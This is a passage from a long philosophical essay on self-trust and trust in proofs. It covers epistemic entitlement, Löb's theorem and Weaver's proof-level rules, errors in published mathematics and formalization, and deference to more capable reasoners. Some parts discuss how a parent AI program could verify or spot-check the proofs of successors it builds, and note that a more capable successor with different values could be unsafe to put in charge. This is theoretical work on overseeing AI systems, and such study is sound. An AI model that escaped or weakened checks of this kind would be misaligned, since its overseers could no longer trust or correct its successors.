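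The last diagnosis on the list shows a difference between the gauge and human faculties. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if our eyesight were unreliable at random, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. Checking sight by sight can therefore fail, while Roxanne's test cannot, so passing the check is some evidence against random error, though not against an error that keeps our beliefs consistent. Similarly, a mathematician who repeats a calculation and gets the same answer has reason to rule out a random slip, but not a false axiom she used both times.

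### Trust that needs no evidence

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said that using reason to prove reason reliable was as ridiculous as settling doubts about a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest. Reid thought we know through common sense, without proof, that our faculties are reliable. But common sense is itself one of those faculties. If we may trust it on its own authority, we seem to learn that it is reliable even more easily than Roxanne, who relied on her gas gauge's own readings, learned that the gauge was. By that standard, a guru's followers could learn that he is reliable just by hearing him say so.

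In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Richard Foley gave up on finding a guarantee that one's faculties are reliable. He argued that every inquiry requires some faith in them that no further inquiry can replace. In his view, a person can still be rational if her opinions would survive her own most searching criticism. Real mathematicians can meet this standard, but someone could meet it and still be badly wrong.

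Michael Bergmann argued in 2004 that circularity is a problem when a person has reason to doubt the faculty in question, but not otherwise. Someone who has no reason to doubt her colour vision may rely on it even when her beliefs about its reliability come from using it. If she learns that it may be faulty, she loses her justification for the beliefs it gives her and cannot use those beliefs to restore it. On this account, most mathematicians may trust their own reasoning, but one who has just found a contradiction in her axioms needs support from another source.

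Wright looks for a right to trust that doesn't depend on evidence, which he calls "entitlement". In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), he considers the belief that I am not now in a long and coherent dream. A test can give me evidence for this only if I really carry it out, and I might be dreaming that I did. Similarly, when I measure a desk, I should be no more confident in the result than in the tape measure and my use of it. So perhaps I cannot get evidence that I am awake. Wright thinks it doesn't follow that I have no warrant of any kind to suppose I am, which is the stronger claim the sceptic needs.

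One kind of entitlement comes from an argument by Hans Reichenbach. Wright imagines Crusoe starving on an island where the only food is strange fruit. Crusoe has no evidence that the fruit is edible, but eating it cannot turn out worse than starving, so he should act as if it is edible. Similarly, if nature is regular, induction is the best way to predict it, and if it is not, no other method will do better. Wright suggests that we may therefore accept that nature is regular, meaning that we may reason and act on that assumption even without evidence for it.

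In *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, Graham and Pedersen trace a different notion of entitlement to a 1993 paper by Tyler Burge. For Burge, people can have an entitlement they don't understand and could not put into words. For example, a mathematician partway through a long proof is entitled to rely on her memory of the earlier lines. She does not have to add the premise that her memory is good, and adding it would not improve her proof.

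Being entitled to trust some things without evidence does not entitle people to believe anything they like, according to *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026), which applies the idea to language models. Inquiry would collapse without trust in the senses, but not if someone who claims an entitlement to believe in genies gave up that belief. The paper also describes "misplaced" entitlements, where someone treats a claim as a foundation of inquiry although it is open to evidence like any other.

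An older sceptical argument is known as the problem of the criterion. To know which beliefs are true, we must first know which sources are reliable, but to know which sources are reliable, we must first know that some of their results are true. So we can know neither. Entitlement is meant to break the circle, but a sceptic can agree that we have to rely on our faculties to live and still deny that this makes our beliefs any more likely to be true, and Crusoe's reasoning gives him no evidence about the fruit. In *Entitlement and rationality*, Jenkins (2007) examined several ways of showing that entitlement makes acceptance rational from the standpoint of knowledge, and concluded that none works. Wright himself raised a further worry, which he calls leaching, that if we accept the foundations without evidence, everything that rests on them may be no more secure. *Epistemic entitlement and the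 leaching problem* argues that he has not removed this worry.

If the sceptic is right, human self-trust is not reasonable in the required sense, and the argument from human reasoners fails. But the sceptic's argument applies equally to trust in axioms and proof checkers, so it is no reason to prefer a machine that acts only on proofs. Comparing such a machine with a self-trusting agent requires setting scepticism aside for both.

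### Examining a mind with itself

Yudkowsky discussed the same problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), five years before the tiling paper. He asks why he should trust his brain or Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts). He examines both as he would anything else, by asking how well they have worked and why, rather than declaring either beyond question. He admits that he has only his present mind to do this with.

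Observations alone cannot justify trust in one's own faculties. If three of the first nine balls drawn from an urn are red, someone who thinks the maker picked the proportion of red balls at random will give the next ball a 4 in 11 chance of being red. Someone who thinks the urn began with ten red and ten white balls will give it a 7 in 11 chance. Yudkowsky also imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, but they take those failures as a reason to expect their way of reasoning to work next time.

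To show that he isn't defending circular logic in general, he describes a sheet of paper with two claims on it: that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If believing the sheet were a way to learn the mass of helium, one could learn about the world without looking at it. By contrast, a brain shaped by natural selection has interacted with the world, so there is some explanation of how its beliefs might come to be true.

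Yudkowsky thinks common sense can tell such "reflective loops" from circular logic, but he concedes that someone could also call a scrap of paper that says "Trust me" a reflective loop. A better test is whether the examination could have gone badly. If his own methods had kept failing, those same methods would have led him to change them. Neither the scrap of paper nor Roxanne's procedure could have produced a bad result, and the backward creatures count every failure in their favour. The test explains why we should prefer our way of reasoning to theirs, but it will appeal only to someone who already regards failure as a bad sign, so it gives the creatures no reason to agree.

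### What one may accept and what one can derive

A formal theory T can yield the same kind of record as Roxanne's. Whenever T proves φ, it also proves □φ, so it can prove "φ is provable, and φ" for each of its theorems. This record is always perfect, even for an unsound theory such as PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Roxanne generalizes from her record, but T has no inductive rule for doing so, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove the generalization in any other way unless it is inconsistent.

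In both cases a system fails to certify itself from within, but the failures are different. Roxanne can easily conclude that her gauge is reliable, and the objection is that her reasoning doesn't justify that conclusion. Löb's theorem is about which sentences a theory can derive, not what anyone is justified in accepting. Derivability and justification can each occur without the other. We have good reason to trust PA, although it cannot derive its own soundness, and no reason to trust an inconsistent theory, although it can derive its own soundness because it can derive every sentence.

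A licence to trust without proof therefore need not conflict with the theorem. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026), for example, requires only that a theory of truth be consistent with the statement that it is sound, not that it prove this statement, before we trust it. PA passes this test if it is sound. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" fails, because it proves that it proves 0 = 1, so its soundness would imply that 0 = 1. But a theory can pass the test without being sound. If ZF is consistent, PA with the added axiom "ZF is inconsistent" passes, even though the axiom is false.

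### Writing the entitlement into a machine

An engineer might try to give a machine the same right by adding to its theory the axiom "whatever this theory proves, with this axiom included, is true". This is the self-endorsing axiom that Demski warned Rogers about. Adding it to any theory that contains arithmetic makes the theory inconsistent, because the theory then proves its own soundness schema. Yudkowsky had to write the false claim about helium on his sheet as a separate line, but in such a theory the first line would have been enough to prove it.

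The machine would face the same problem if it accepted the axiom without believing it. Wright requires that anyone who accepts a proposition be disposed to accept its consequences. A reasoner who also knows what she accepts meets the conditions of Löb's theorem, with acceptance in place of belief. So if she accepts that everything she will ever accept is true, she can come to accept anything. By Wright's standard she would then lose the entitlement, because it lasts only while she has no sufficient reason to think the proposition false. She could still accept that her reasoning is generally reliable.

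Burge's mathematician relies on her memory without using its reliability as a premise, which suggests another approach. The corresponding device in a formal theory is a rule of inference that allows one to conclude φ after proving □φ. Weaver included a similar rule in earlier systems, where a proof that φ is assertible allows one to assert φ. He justifies it in stages, first accepting proofs that use the rule once, then those that use it twice, and so on. If T is sound, it proves □φ only when φ is already provable, so the rule for provability is safe and adds no theorems, though it might let one avoid writing out a very long proof.

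But this rule does not help the parent program, which has to argue from the mere supposition that its offspring will find a proof. Extending the rule to suppositions would turn it back into the soundness schema. A machine could therefore have the kind of entitlement that a mathematician relies on in a proof, but that entitlement would not allow it to approve a successor in advance.

A machine that does not rely on proof might be freer to trust itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that estimates mathematical quantities from arguments that need not be proofs. Suppose the program learns that there is an argument that some quantity is large, but has not seen the argument. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate at once. The paper suggests that an explicit rule might allow this, and notes that Löb's theorem and similar obstacles don't seem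 to apply. Even if this conjecture is correct, the program might be no more justified in trusting itself than Roxanne is in trusting the gauge.

The argument about Crusoe is also harder to apply to a machine that builds successors. People have to use their own minds because they have nothing else to think with, just as Crusoe has nothing to eat but the fruit. But a parent machine can refuse to build its offspring, or check each of the offspring's proofs before letting it act. If the offspring's reasoning is unsound, trusting it could be much worse than either alternative. The parent therefore needs evidence about the offspring, as Crusoe would need evidence about the fruit if he had other food.

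## How mathematicians come to rely on proofs they have not checked

A mathematician may use a theorem because she knows the colleague who stated it well, without knowing anything about the proof. Fallenstein's 2013 parable in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* shows how this could go wrong. A young mathematician tells you that your problem follows easily from a surprising theorem. When you ask for the proof, she says that she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does and states nothing without checking it. The advisor's proof is that she heard it from her own advisor. The line of advisors goes back forever, because the story is set in a world without a beginning. Everyone in the line has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

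Fallenstein concludes that the chain from someone who accepts a theorem to someone who proved it directly must be finite. For formal theories this seems to follow from Löb's theorem, because each advisor has to use a weaker theory than her student, and such a chain eventually ends. Fallenstein wanted something other than mathematical strength to decrease along the chain, and she found it in a proposal by Weaver.

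### Counting the levels of proof

Weaver's rule lets a machine act once it has proved in PA that an action is safe, or that the action's safety is provable, or that this provability is itself provable, and so on. The machine can then use a lemma without checking its proof if the lemma is displayed by a theorem prover known to reason in PA, just as it can act on its assistant's signal.

The machine has to keep track of the levels because, as Weaver shows, dropping the words "it is provable that" can turn a theorem into a false statement. PA proves "if it is provable that PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is a form of Gödel's second theorem. Without those words, the statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false if PA is consistent.

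Fallenstein and Yudkowsky were sceptical at first, because the prover might follow the same rule as the machine and display lemmas that it knows only to be provable, or provably provable. This problem disappears if the prover also displays the number of levels. A prover that takes a lemma from another display marked 1584 must mark it at least 1585. The number falls by at least one at each step back along the chain, so within 1585 steps the chain reaches a prover that proved the lemma directly.

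If the display leaves out the number, the machine can prove only that there is some number of levels, and the rule does not let it act. A programmer could extend the rule to cover this case, which would be safe if PA is sound. But the machine then could not use lemmas from a prover that follows the extended rule. One could try to end the series of extensions with a self-referential rule, under which a machine accepts φ when it finds a proof in PA that either φ is true or followers of this rule accept φ. Write Aφ for "followers of this rule accept φ", and suppose that they eventually find every proof. The following argument then works in PA.

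1. If "φ or Aφ" is provable, then Aφ. This is the rule.
2. So if "φ or Aφ" is provable, then φ or Aφ.

The second line is an instance of the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "φ or Aφ". Followers of the rule therefore accept every φ, including 0 = 1. They are in the same position as the endless line of advisors, since they accept φ only because followers of the rule accept it.

### Whether real chains end

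The philosopher John Hardwig defended a principle of testimony in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991). If A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too, even if A doesn't have B's evidence or couldn't follow it. Hardwig thought that modern research, including mathematics, depends on this kind of trust. One of his examples was Louis de Branges's 1984 proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which needed an inequality from outside de Branges's field. De Branges asked a colleague, Walter Gautschi, to test the inequality on a computer, and Gautschi telephoned Richard Askey, who recognised it as a consequence of a result he and George Gasper had published in 1976.

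Every advisor in the parable could appeal to Hardwig's principle. The principle explains how good reasons pass from one person to another, but someone must have had those reasons first.

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the topologist William Thurston recalled noticing as a young mathematician that people in a field rely on many results that have no written source, and that they know some published theorems to be false. This made him suspicious. But when he asked about a result, people could explain the proof to him or send him to another person or a text that did. He came to think that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about its ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments. However, Thurston was unusually able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and most people who use a theorem never ask about its proof.

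Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a similar case in 1979, in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs". They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, doubting it, simplifying the proof, teaching it and using it elsewhere. They thought computer-generated proofs that programs are correct would never earn the same confidence, because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to treat this way. According to Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, the 1979 paper's main claim was about where trust comes from, and it survives the success of proof-checking software, which many people regard as a refutation of the paper.

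De Millo and his co-authors described how an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's work, neither could. A third group then found a new proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group reconsidered. In this case, the new proof was more useful than careful reading by motivated experts. But few theorems attract so much attention. The 1979 paper repeats Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignores. For those, the author and perhaps one referee may be the only people who have checked the proof.

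### How mathematicians read proofs

Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians about how they read published proofs. They identified three strategies: reading line by line, dividing the proof into modules, and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who had read it. In a sequel with the same title (2014), they put the same questions to 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, whose answers largely agreed with the interviews. These mathematicians said they usually read published proofs for ideas they could use, and much less often to check whether the proofs were correct.

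In the survey, 92 per cent agreed that when they read a proof in a respected journal, they often skim it first for the main ideas. But Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians reading whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming. An earlier experiment of theirs had a similar result, but critics objected that its proofs were too short to be typical. Mathematicians may therefore read more carefully than they say they do, at least while their eye movements are being recorded. Neither the survey nor the eye-tracking shows how often they read a proof at all before using its theorem.

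Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, tested whether an author's name affects how convincing an argument seems. They asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to rate three arguments from 0 to 100 per cent. The arguments were an informal one by Timothy Gowers about the digits of π, a picture by J. E. Littlewood that supports a fixed-point theorem, and a textbook proof by induction. For each argument, about half of the participants, chosen at random, learned its source.

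Participants who knew that Gowers had written the first argument rated it 8 points higher on average. Littlewood's name raised the researchers' ratings of the picture by 17 points, but it did not raise the students' ratings. Many of the students had learned that a picture is never a proof. Naming the textbook that the induction proof came from made no difference to its ratings. A textbook may carry less authority than a famous name, so a second experiment with 71 American mathematicians replaced this proof with a harder one by George Pólya, but his name made no difference either. In a third experiment, 214 mathematicians were told to use only the information in the argument, and the names of Gowers and Littlewood still raised their ratings.

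Inglis and Mejia-Ramos infer that authority affects only the doubt that remains after someone has read an argument. If so, it should have little effect on how readers judge short proofs they can follow for themselves. It may matter more for the long proofs in most research papers, which leave readers with plenty of doubt and were beyond the scope of the experiment. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos mention a mathematician who thought Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture must be right because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable and the community would have found any mistake. In a smaller study, *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or a student had written them.

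Mathematicians who read a proof carefully can still disagree about whether it is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure ones to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident. Those who accepted it mostly kept to their view after hearing an objection that others had raised, which suggests that they had a different standard rather than having overlooked a step.

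Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that mathematicians disagree mostly about unusual cases. The 94 mathematicians in their study disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and knew that colleagues might not share their judgement, but there was a strong consensus on typical proofs by standard methods. This matters for relying on colleagues, because "I checked the proof" would mean different things from different people if they disagreed about typical proofs too. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) conclude that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a theorem on someone's authority, and sometimes remain less than fully convinced by a proof they have read.

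### Mistakes in trusted proofs

The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as the primes are of the whole numbers, and the classification theorem lists them all. Its proof runs to over ten thousand pages, according to Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the project, declared it complete in the early 1980s. But the case of the "quasithin" groups depended on a manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof of more than 1,200 pages.

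For about twenty years, mathematicians used a theorem that nobody had completely proved. Anyone who traced the quasithin case back to its source would have found an unfinished manuscript, which is about as close as real mathematics comes to Fallenstein's parable. Aschbacher and Smith's work showed that the list was right, so the theorems that depended on it still held. If the list had been wrong, the affected theorems would have been easier to find than usual, because many authors state when they use the classification.

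In "The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations" (2014), the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky recalls lecturing in 1999 and 2000 on a theory that relied on a paper he had written in 1993. Pierre Deligne attended, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky only then found that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated. He proved a weaker one that was enough for the applications. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it before he found the error, and none had noticed it.

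Another mistake lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published a counterexample to a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had announced about a decade earlier, but he could not say where their proof failed. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. He concluded that hardly anyone checks a difficult technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments known to be right. If 50 readers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that at least one notices it is 92 per cent. But readers who trust the author, or who assume that the other 49 have been careful, may have almost no chance of noticing it, so having many such readers adds little evidence that the proof is correct.

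Mistakes can also spread from one paper to the papers that rely on it. In 2020 five computer scientists announced a celebrated theorem about what a limited computer can verify by questioning two powerful provers that share quantum entanglement. Their proof relied on earlier work, which relied on a paper by one of the five, Thomas Vidick, that turned out to contain a mistake. They replaced the faulty part the same year. Stoimenow (2012) points out in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* that a flaw in one proof can undermine everything that builds on it, and that people who apply a theorem often lack the knowledge to understand its proof. He also fears that readers who report mistakes become outcasts, because authors and journals see them as a threat to their own reputations.

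Nobody knows how common serious mistakes are. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used AI models to search tens of thousands of papers and reports errors in 3.6 to 13.6 per cent of them, depending on the field. These figures are weak evidence because the paper gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1 per cent in some places and zero in others, and describes no systematic check by people. It also lists seven papers by Leonhard Euler as containing errors or gaps, but for four of them it records that the model's attempt was wrong too.

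### Errors that formalization finds

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof down to its smallest steps, once somebody has written it in the program's formal language. The best-known use of one began because referees could not finish checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers usually stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from Samuel Ferguson, that combined some 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

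Hales wanted more certainty than the referees' 99 per cent, so he started a project called Flyspeck to write a formal version of the proof that a proof assistant could check. He and his collaborators completed it in 2014. They found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem held. A person who accepts it today no longer has to rely on Hales's calculations or the referees' checking, but she still has to rely on the proof assistant and on someone's judgement that the formal statement means what Kepler meant.

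That judgement is easy to get slightly wrong. Kallel and El Louadi report an observation by a reader named Scharf in 2017. The formal theorem bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r,

where the constant c may be different for each packing, while the intended statement has one constant for all packings. For the conjecture as people usually understand it, the weaker statement is enough, because for any one packing c/r shrinks to zero as r grows. But the proof assistant could not have detected the difference. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could settle such questions entirely, since to compare a formal statement with an informal idea, a program would need a formal version of the idea, and somebody would have to judge whether that version was faithful.

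Browning and colleagues provide the best recent evidence about published theorems. Over ten months they wrote formal statements of the main results of 50 of the 207 papers published in the *Annals* since 2020. They reviewed these statements, then had AI models search for mistakes. In seven cases the published theorem was false as stated because a hypothesis was missing. Nearly all of these slips were trivial. For example, one theorem has a factor log ℓ and fails when ℓ = 1, because log 1 = 0. In another 11 cases the team had introduced the mistake when formalizing the theorem.

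By 2 October 2026, other people had submitted formal proofs, many produced by AI systems, of 40 of the 50 results, so at most ten of the corrected theorems can be false. This is encouraging, but the team mostly chose theorems that were easy to state formally. A formal proof may also take a different route from the published proof and leave mistakes in the published one undetected. Browning and colleagues also found that authors in some fields leave out conventions that every expert knows, such as which of several meanings of "solution" they intend. An outsider who relies on such a theorem without reading the proof could misapply it even though it is true.

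Other projects in 2026 checked whole proofs and also found mistakes that did not overturn the theorem. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, found many errors and omissions in a proof about whole numbers and resolved them all, without using a language model. *GenLimitLib* (2026) describes a gap in the proof of a theorem about generating languages, and a short repair that leaves the theorem unchanged. Gaps were also found in the arguments of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a paper written with the help of AI, after several independent AI reviews had missed them.

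Often, though, an apparent error in a paper is an error in the formal version. *Maestro* (2026) lists 22 formal statements, taken from collections of test problems, that an AI system proved false. In one, the writer had typed "f 1/2" for the value of f at one half, which in the proof assistant means half the value of f at 1. Most of the others were also mistranslated, and only one of the 22 was already wrong in the paper it came from.

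*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) records 25 suspected gaps in a part of the proof that Vidick and his colleagues had repaired. An audit found nothing wrong in nine cases, and changes to the formalization resolved the other 16.

These projects do not give an error rate, because people tend to formalize theorems they already believe and write up the attempts that succeed. They do support Thurston's view that experts can be right about a theorem while getting details of the proof wrong, as happened with the classification. But sometimes the theorem is false too, as Simpson's counterexample shows.

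### Proof on demand

A commenter on Fallenstein's post thought that people deal with long chains of trust in two ways. They treat a theorem they got from someone else as only probable, and become less confident with each further link. Occasionally, someone also asks for the proof, checks it, and becomes a new authority for others to rely on.

Suppose each link has an independent 2 per cent chance of introducing a mistake. The chance of having no mistakes after 50 links is then only 36 per cent. If somebody checks the proof thoroughly at every fifth link, the chance that no mistake has been introduced since the last check stays above 90 per cent. This assumes that the checks take place, but Voevodsky's lemma went six years without one. Weaver's machine enforces its count, whereas a mathematician who cites a theorem rarely knows how many links separate her from the last person who read the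 proof.

How much she trusts the theorem depends instead on rough signs of how many capable people have tested it. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) compares theorems of different standing, including a new thesis result in a reputable journal and a minor result with a very complicated proof from an obscure conference in 1970. Its author would hesitate to bet $10,000 even on a result in a good journal, having seen false ones there. Such signs can also lead mathematicians to underrate good work. *Accepted proofs* (2023) reports that experts put off reading a difficult manuscript because they had never heard of its author, and saw how good it was as soon as they started.

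A mathematician can rely on each theorem she cites while expecting a few of them to be false, like the writer in Makinson's preface paradox. When she trusts a colleague's work, she trusts particular theorems, and she can stop trusting one without giving up the rest. Her trust does not commit her to the general claim that whatever the colleague proves is true, which is the claim Löb's theorem would apply to.

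The parent program could adopt part of this practice by checking a random sample of its offspring's proofs. If it checked one in 100, it would soon detect an offspring that often made mistakes. But if an offspring made a single disastrous mistake, there would be a 99 per cent chance that the parent had not checked that proof. Mathematicians can accept such odds because, unlike the parent, they can usually retract a false theorem and repair what depended on it.

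## Can people trust reasoners more capable than themselves?

A mathematician who doubts a colleague's theorem can usually read the proof, but she may also want to use results from a reasoner whose work she can't follow. Deep Blue's programmers ran it against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without knowing which moves it would play. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and concluded from this that it would try to win and would reason effectively toward that goal.

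### Approving moves one cannot predict

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent later versions of itself. They write in the abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reprints, that an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. They call this the Vingean principle.

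Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to argue, without referring to specific moves, that the program would always play the move its search rated highest and that the search was good at finding winning moves. The theory of tiling agents similarly requires that a successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action". The parent program has to prove "for every action b, if the offspring performs b, then b leads to G" without knowing which b the offspring will choose, and the Löbian obstacle blocks that proof.

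Fallenstein and Soares think expected utility theory is a poor model of reasoning about more capable reasoners. An ideal maximizer has unlimited computing power, so it could calculate its successor's moves. They studied agents that use proofs instead because these were the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, though they doubted that real agents would act on proofs alone.

People also reason this way about themselves. A chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know what she will think of, but she expects her thoughts to be aimed at winning. Deep Blue's makers had more support for their confidence, because the rules of chess define winning exactly and they could play as many practice games as they liked. Even so, the machine lost its 1996 match against Kasparov and the first game of the match it won in 1997. Knowing its method justified their confidence in its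 play as a whole, but not in the result of any one game.

### Handing over a decision

A person who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still ask whether she would do better to rely on the expert's opinions than on her own. If van Fraassen's reflection principle is applied to experts, she should adopt whatever credence she thinks the expert has. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* why this fails for a "modest" expert, who is not certain what an expert would think.

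Suppose you know that an expert will be 70 per cent sure of a hypothesis if it is true and 40 per cent sure if it is false. If you learn that she is 70 per cent sure, you should be certain that the hypothesis is true. She remains at 70 per cent because she doesn't know that her own credence is the expert's. You can't adopt her credence as your own, but you would be right to prefer it to a guess.

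One repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she also learned what the expert's credences are, but this is too permissive. For example, she might be 20 per cent sure of the hypothesis when it is true and 80 per cent sure when it is false. If she learned which of these was the expert's credence, she would become certain of the truth, and so would you. The repaired principle therefore counts you as deferring to her, even though she would lose every time if you let her bet for you.

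Dorst and colleagues therefore propose that deferring to an expert means being willing to let her make any decision for you. They show that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

X is any uncertain quantity, E(X) is the expert's estimate of it, E_π is your own estimate, and t is any number. Your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, should also be at least t.

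The condition is necessary because, if you break it, there is a decision you would not hand over to the expert. Say you value a gamble at only $8 on the supposition that the expert values it at $10 or more, and the choice is between the gamble and a fixed payment of just under $10. If the payment is close enough to $10, the expert will take the gamble exactly when they value it at $10 or more. On that supposition you think it is worth only $8, so you would rather take the payment yourself than let the expert choose. Dorst and colleagues also prove the converse, that someone who satisfies the condition never expects to lose by handing over a decision.

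Total trust leaves room for disagreement. *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident. You think there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. If you learned that Alice was at least 75 per cent sure of rain, you would be 75 per cent sure, but if you learned that she was exactly 75 per cent sure, you would be only 70 per cent sure. Suppose a bet pays you $28 if it rains and costs you $72 if it doesn't. On your own information you should refuse. If you let Alice decide, she will accept whenever she is at least 75 per cent sure, and in those cases the bet is worth 0.75 × 28 − 0.25 × 72 = $3 on average. You gain by delegating, although she will accept some bets that you would refuse if you knew her forecast. If you could hear the forecast first, you would do better still by deciding yourself, so even a worse forecaster can add something to an expert's judgement.

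You can trust an expert about every individual statement and still expect to lose by letting her decide for you. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible situations, to which you assign probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. An option would gain 29 in the first, lose 3 in the second and lose 13 in the third, so you expect it to lose 0.26. The expert would always take the option, because her own probabilities favour it in each situation. Yet you trust her about each statement separately: if you learned she was at least 80 per cent sure of something, you would be at least 80 per cent sure of it too, and likewise for any other percentage.

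This affects the self-trust of logical inductors, because a logical inductor's later self has calculated for longer and is therefore a more capable reasoner. The theorem in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) has nearly this weaker form, because it concerns the reasoner's credence in one sentence at a time. By itself, the theorem doesn't show that the reasoner should leave its decisions to its later self.

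Totally trusting an expert is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on any reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) proves this directly for measures that score all of someone's estimates together. But neither this result nor the one about decisions shows which experts deserve such trust. The one about decisions also assumes that the expert decides by your values and differs from you only in her beliefs. A successor could be far more accurate than its maker about everything and still be a bad choice to put in charge because it had different values.

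Linda Zagzebski argues for a stronger kind of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her view, if I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons rather than be weighed with them. She bases this on self-trust, arguing that anyone who trusts her own faculties must also trust people who have the same qualities to a higher degree. Her rule makes sense for a patient who does worse whenever he second-guesses his doctor. Jennifer Lackey objected that someone who has set aside all her own reasons can no longer notice when the authority says something outrageous. The rule would also make Alice's client disregard what he knows about her overconfidence.

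### A machine that is never wrong

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, under strict definitions of these terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. A more capable reasoner that is accurate and trusted would therefore still be unable to solve some problem that people can solve.

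The main example is a system A that judges whether programs always halt, meaning they eventually stop on every input. The proof uses a program G, which takes as input another program P and a record of A's work on P.

1. If the record is genuine and ends with A's verdict that P always halts, G runs P on this same input and then outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once.
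2. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly judged that P always halts.
3. Suppose A judged that G always halts. Give G its own code and the record of that judgement. G would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible.
4. So an accurate A never says that G always halts.
5. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so by line 2 they can prove that G always halts.

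The people in line 5 succeed because they have an extra premise, that A is accurate. A itself could prove that if A is accurate, G always halts. A second machine with the same premise could solve the problem just as easily. If the people are computable, someone could also write a version of G based on one of them, and that person, if accurate, could never declare it safe. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the Lucas-Penrose argument, since they don't claim that people can outdo every machine.

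The definition of "human-level" also matters, because a system fails to meet it if there is even one program it can't judge, however much better than people it is at everything else. Retraining the system to recognise G doesn't help, because the new system has a G of its own. A time limit doesn't remove the difficulty either. For any number of steps T, a short proof that assumes A is accurate shows that a particular program won't halt within T steps, but A must run for almost T steps before it can give that answer.

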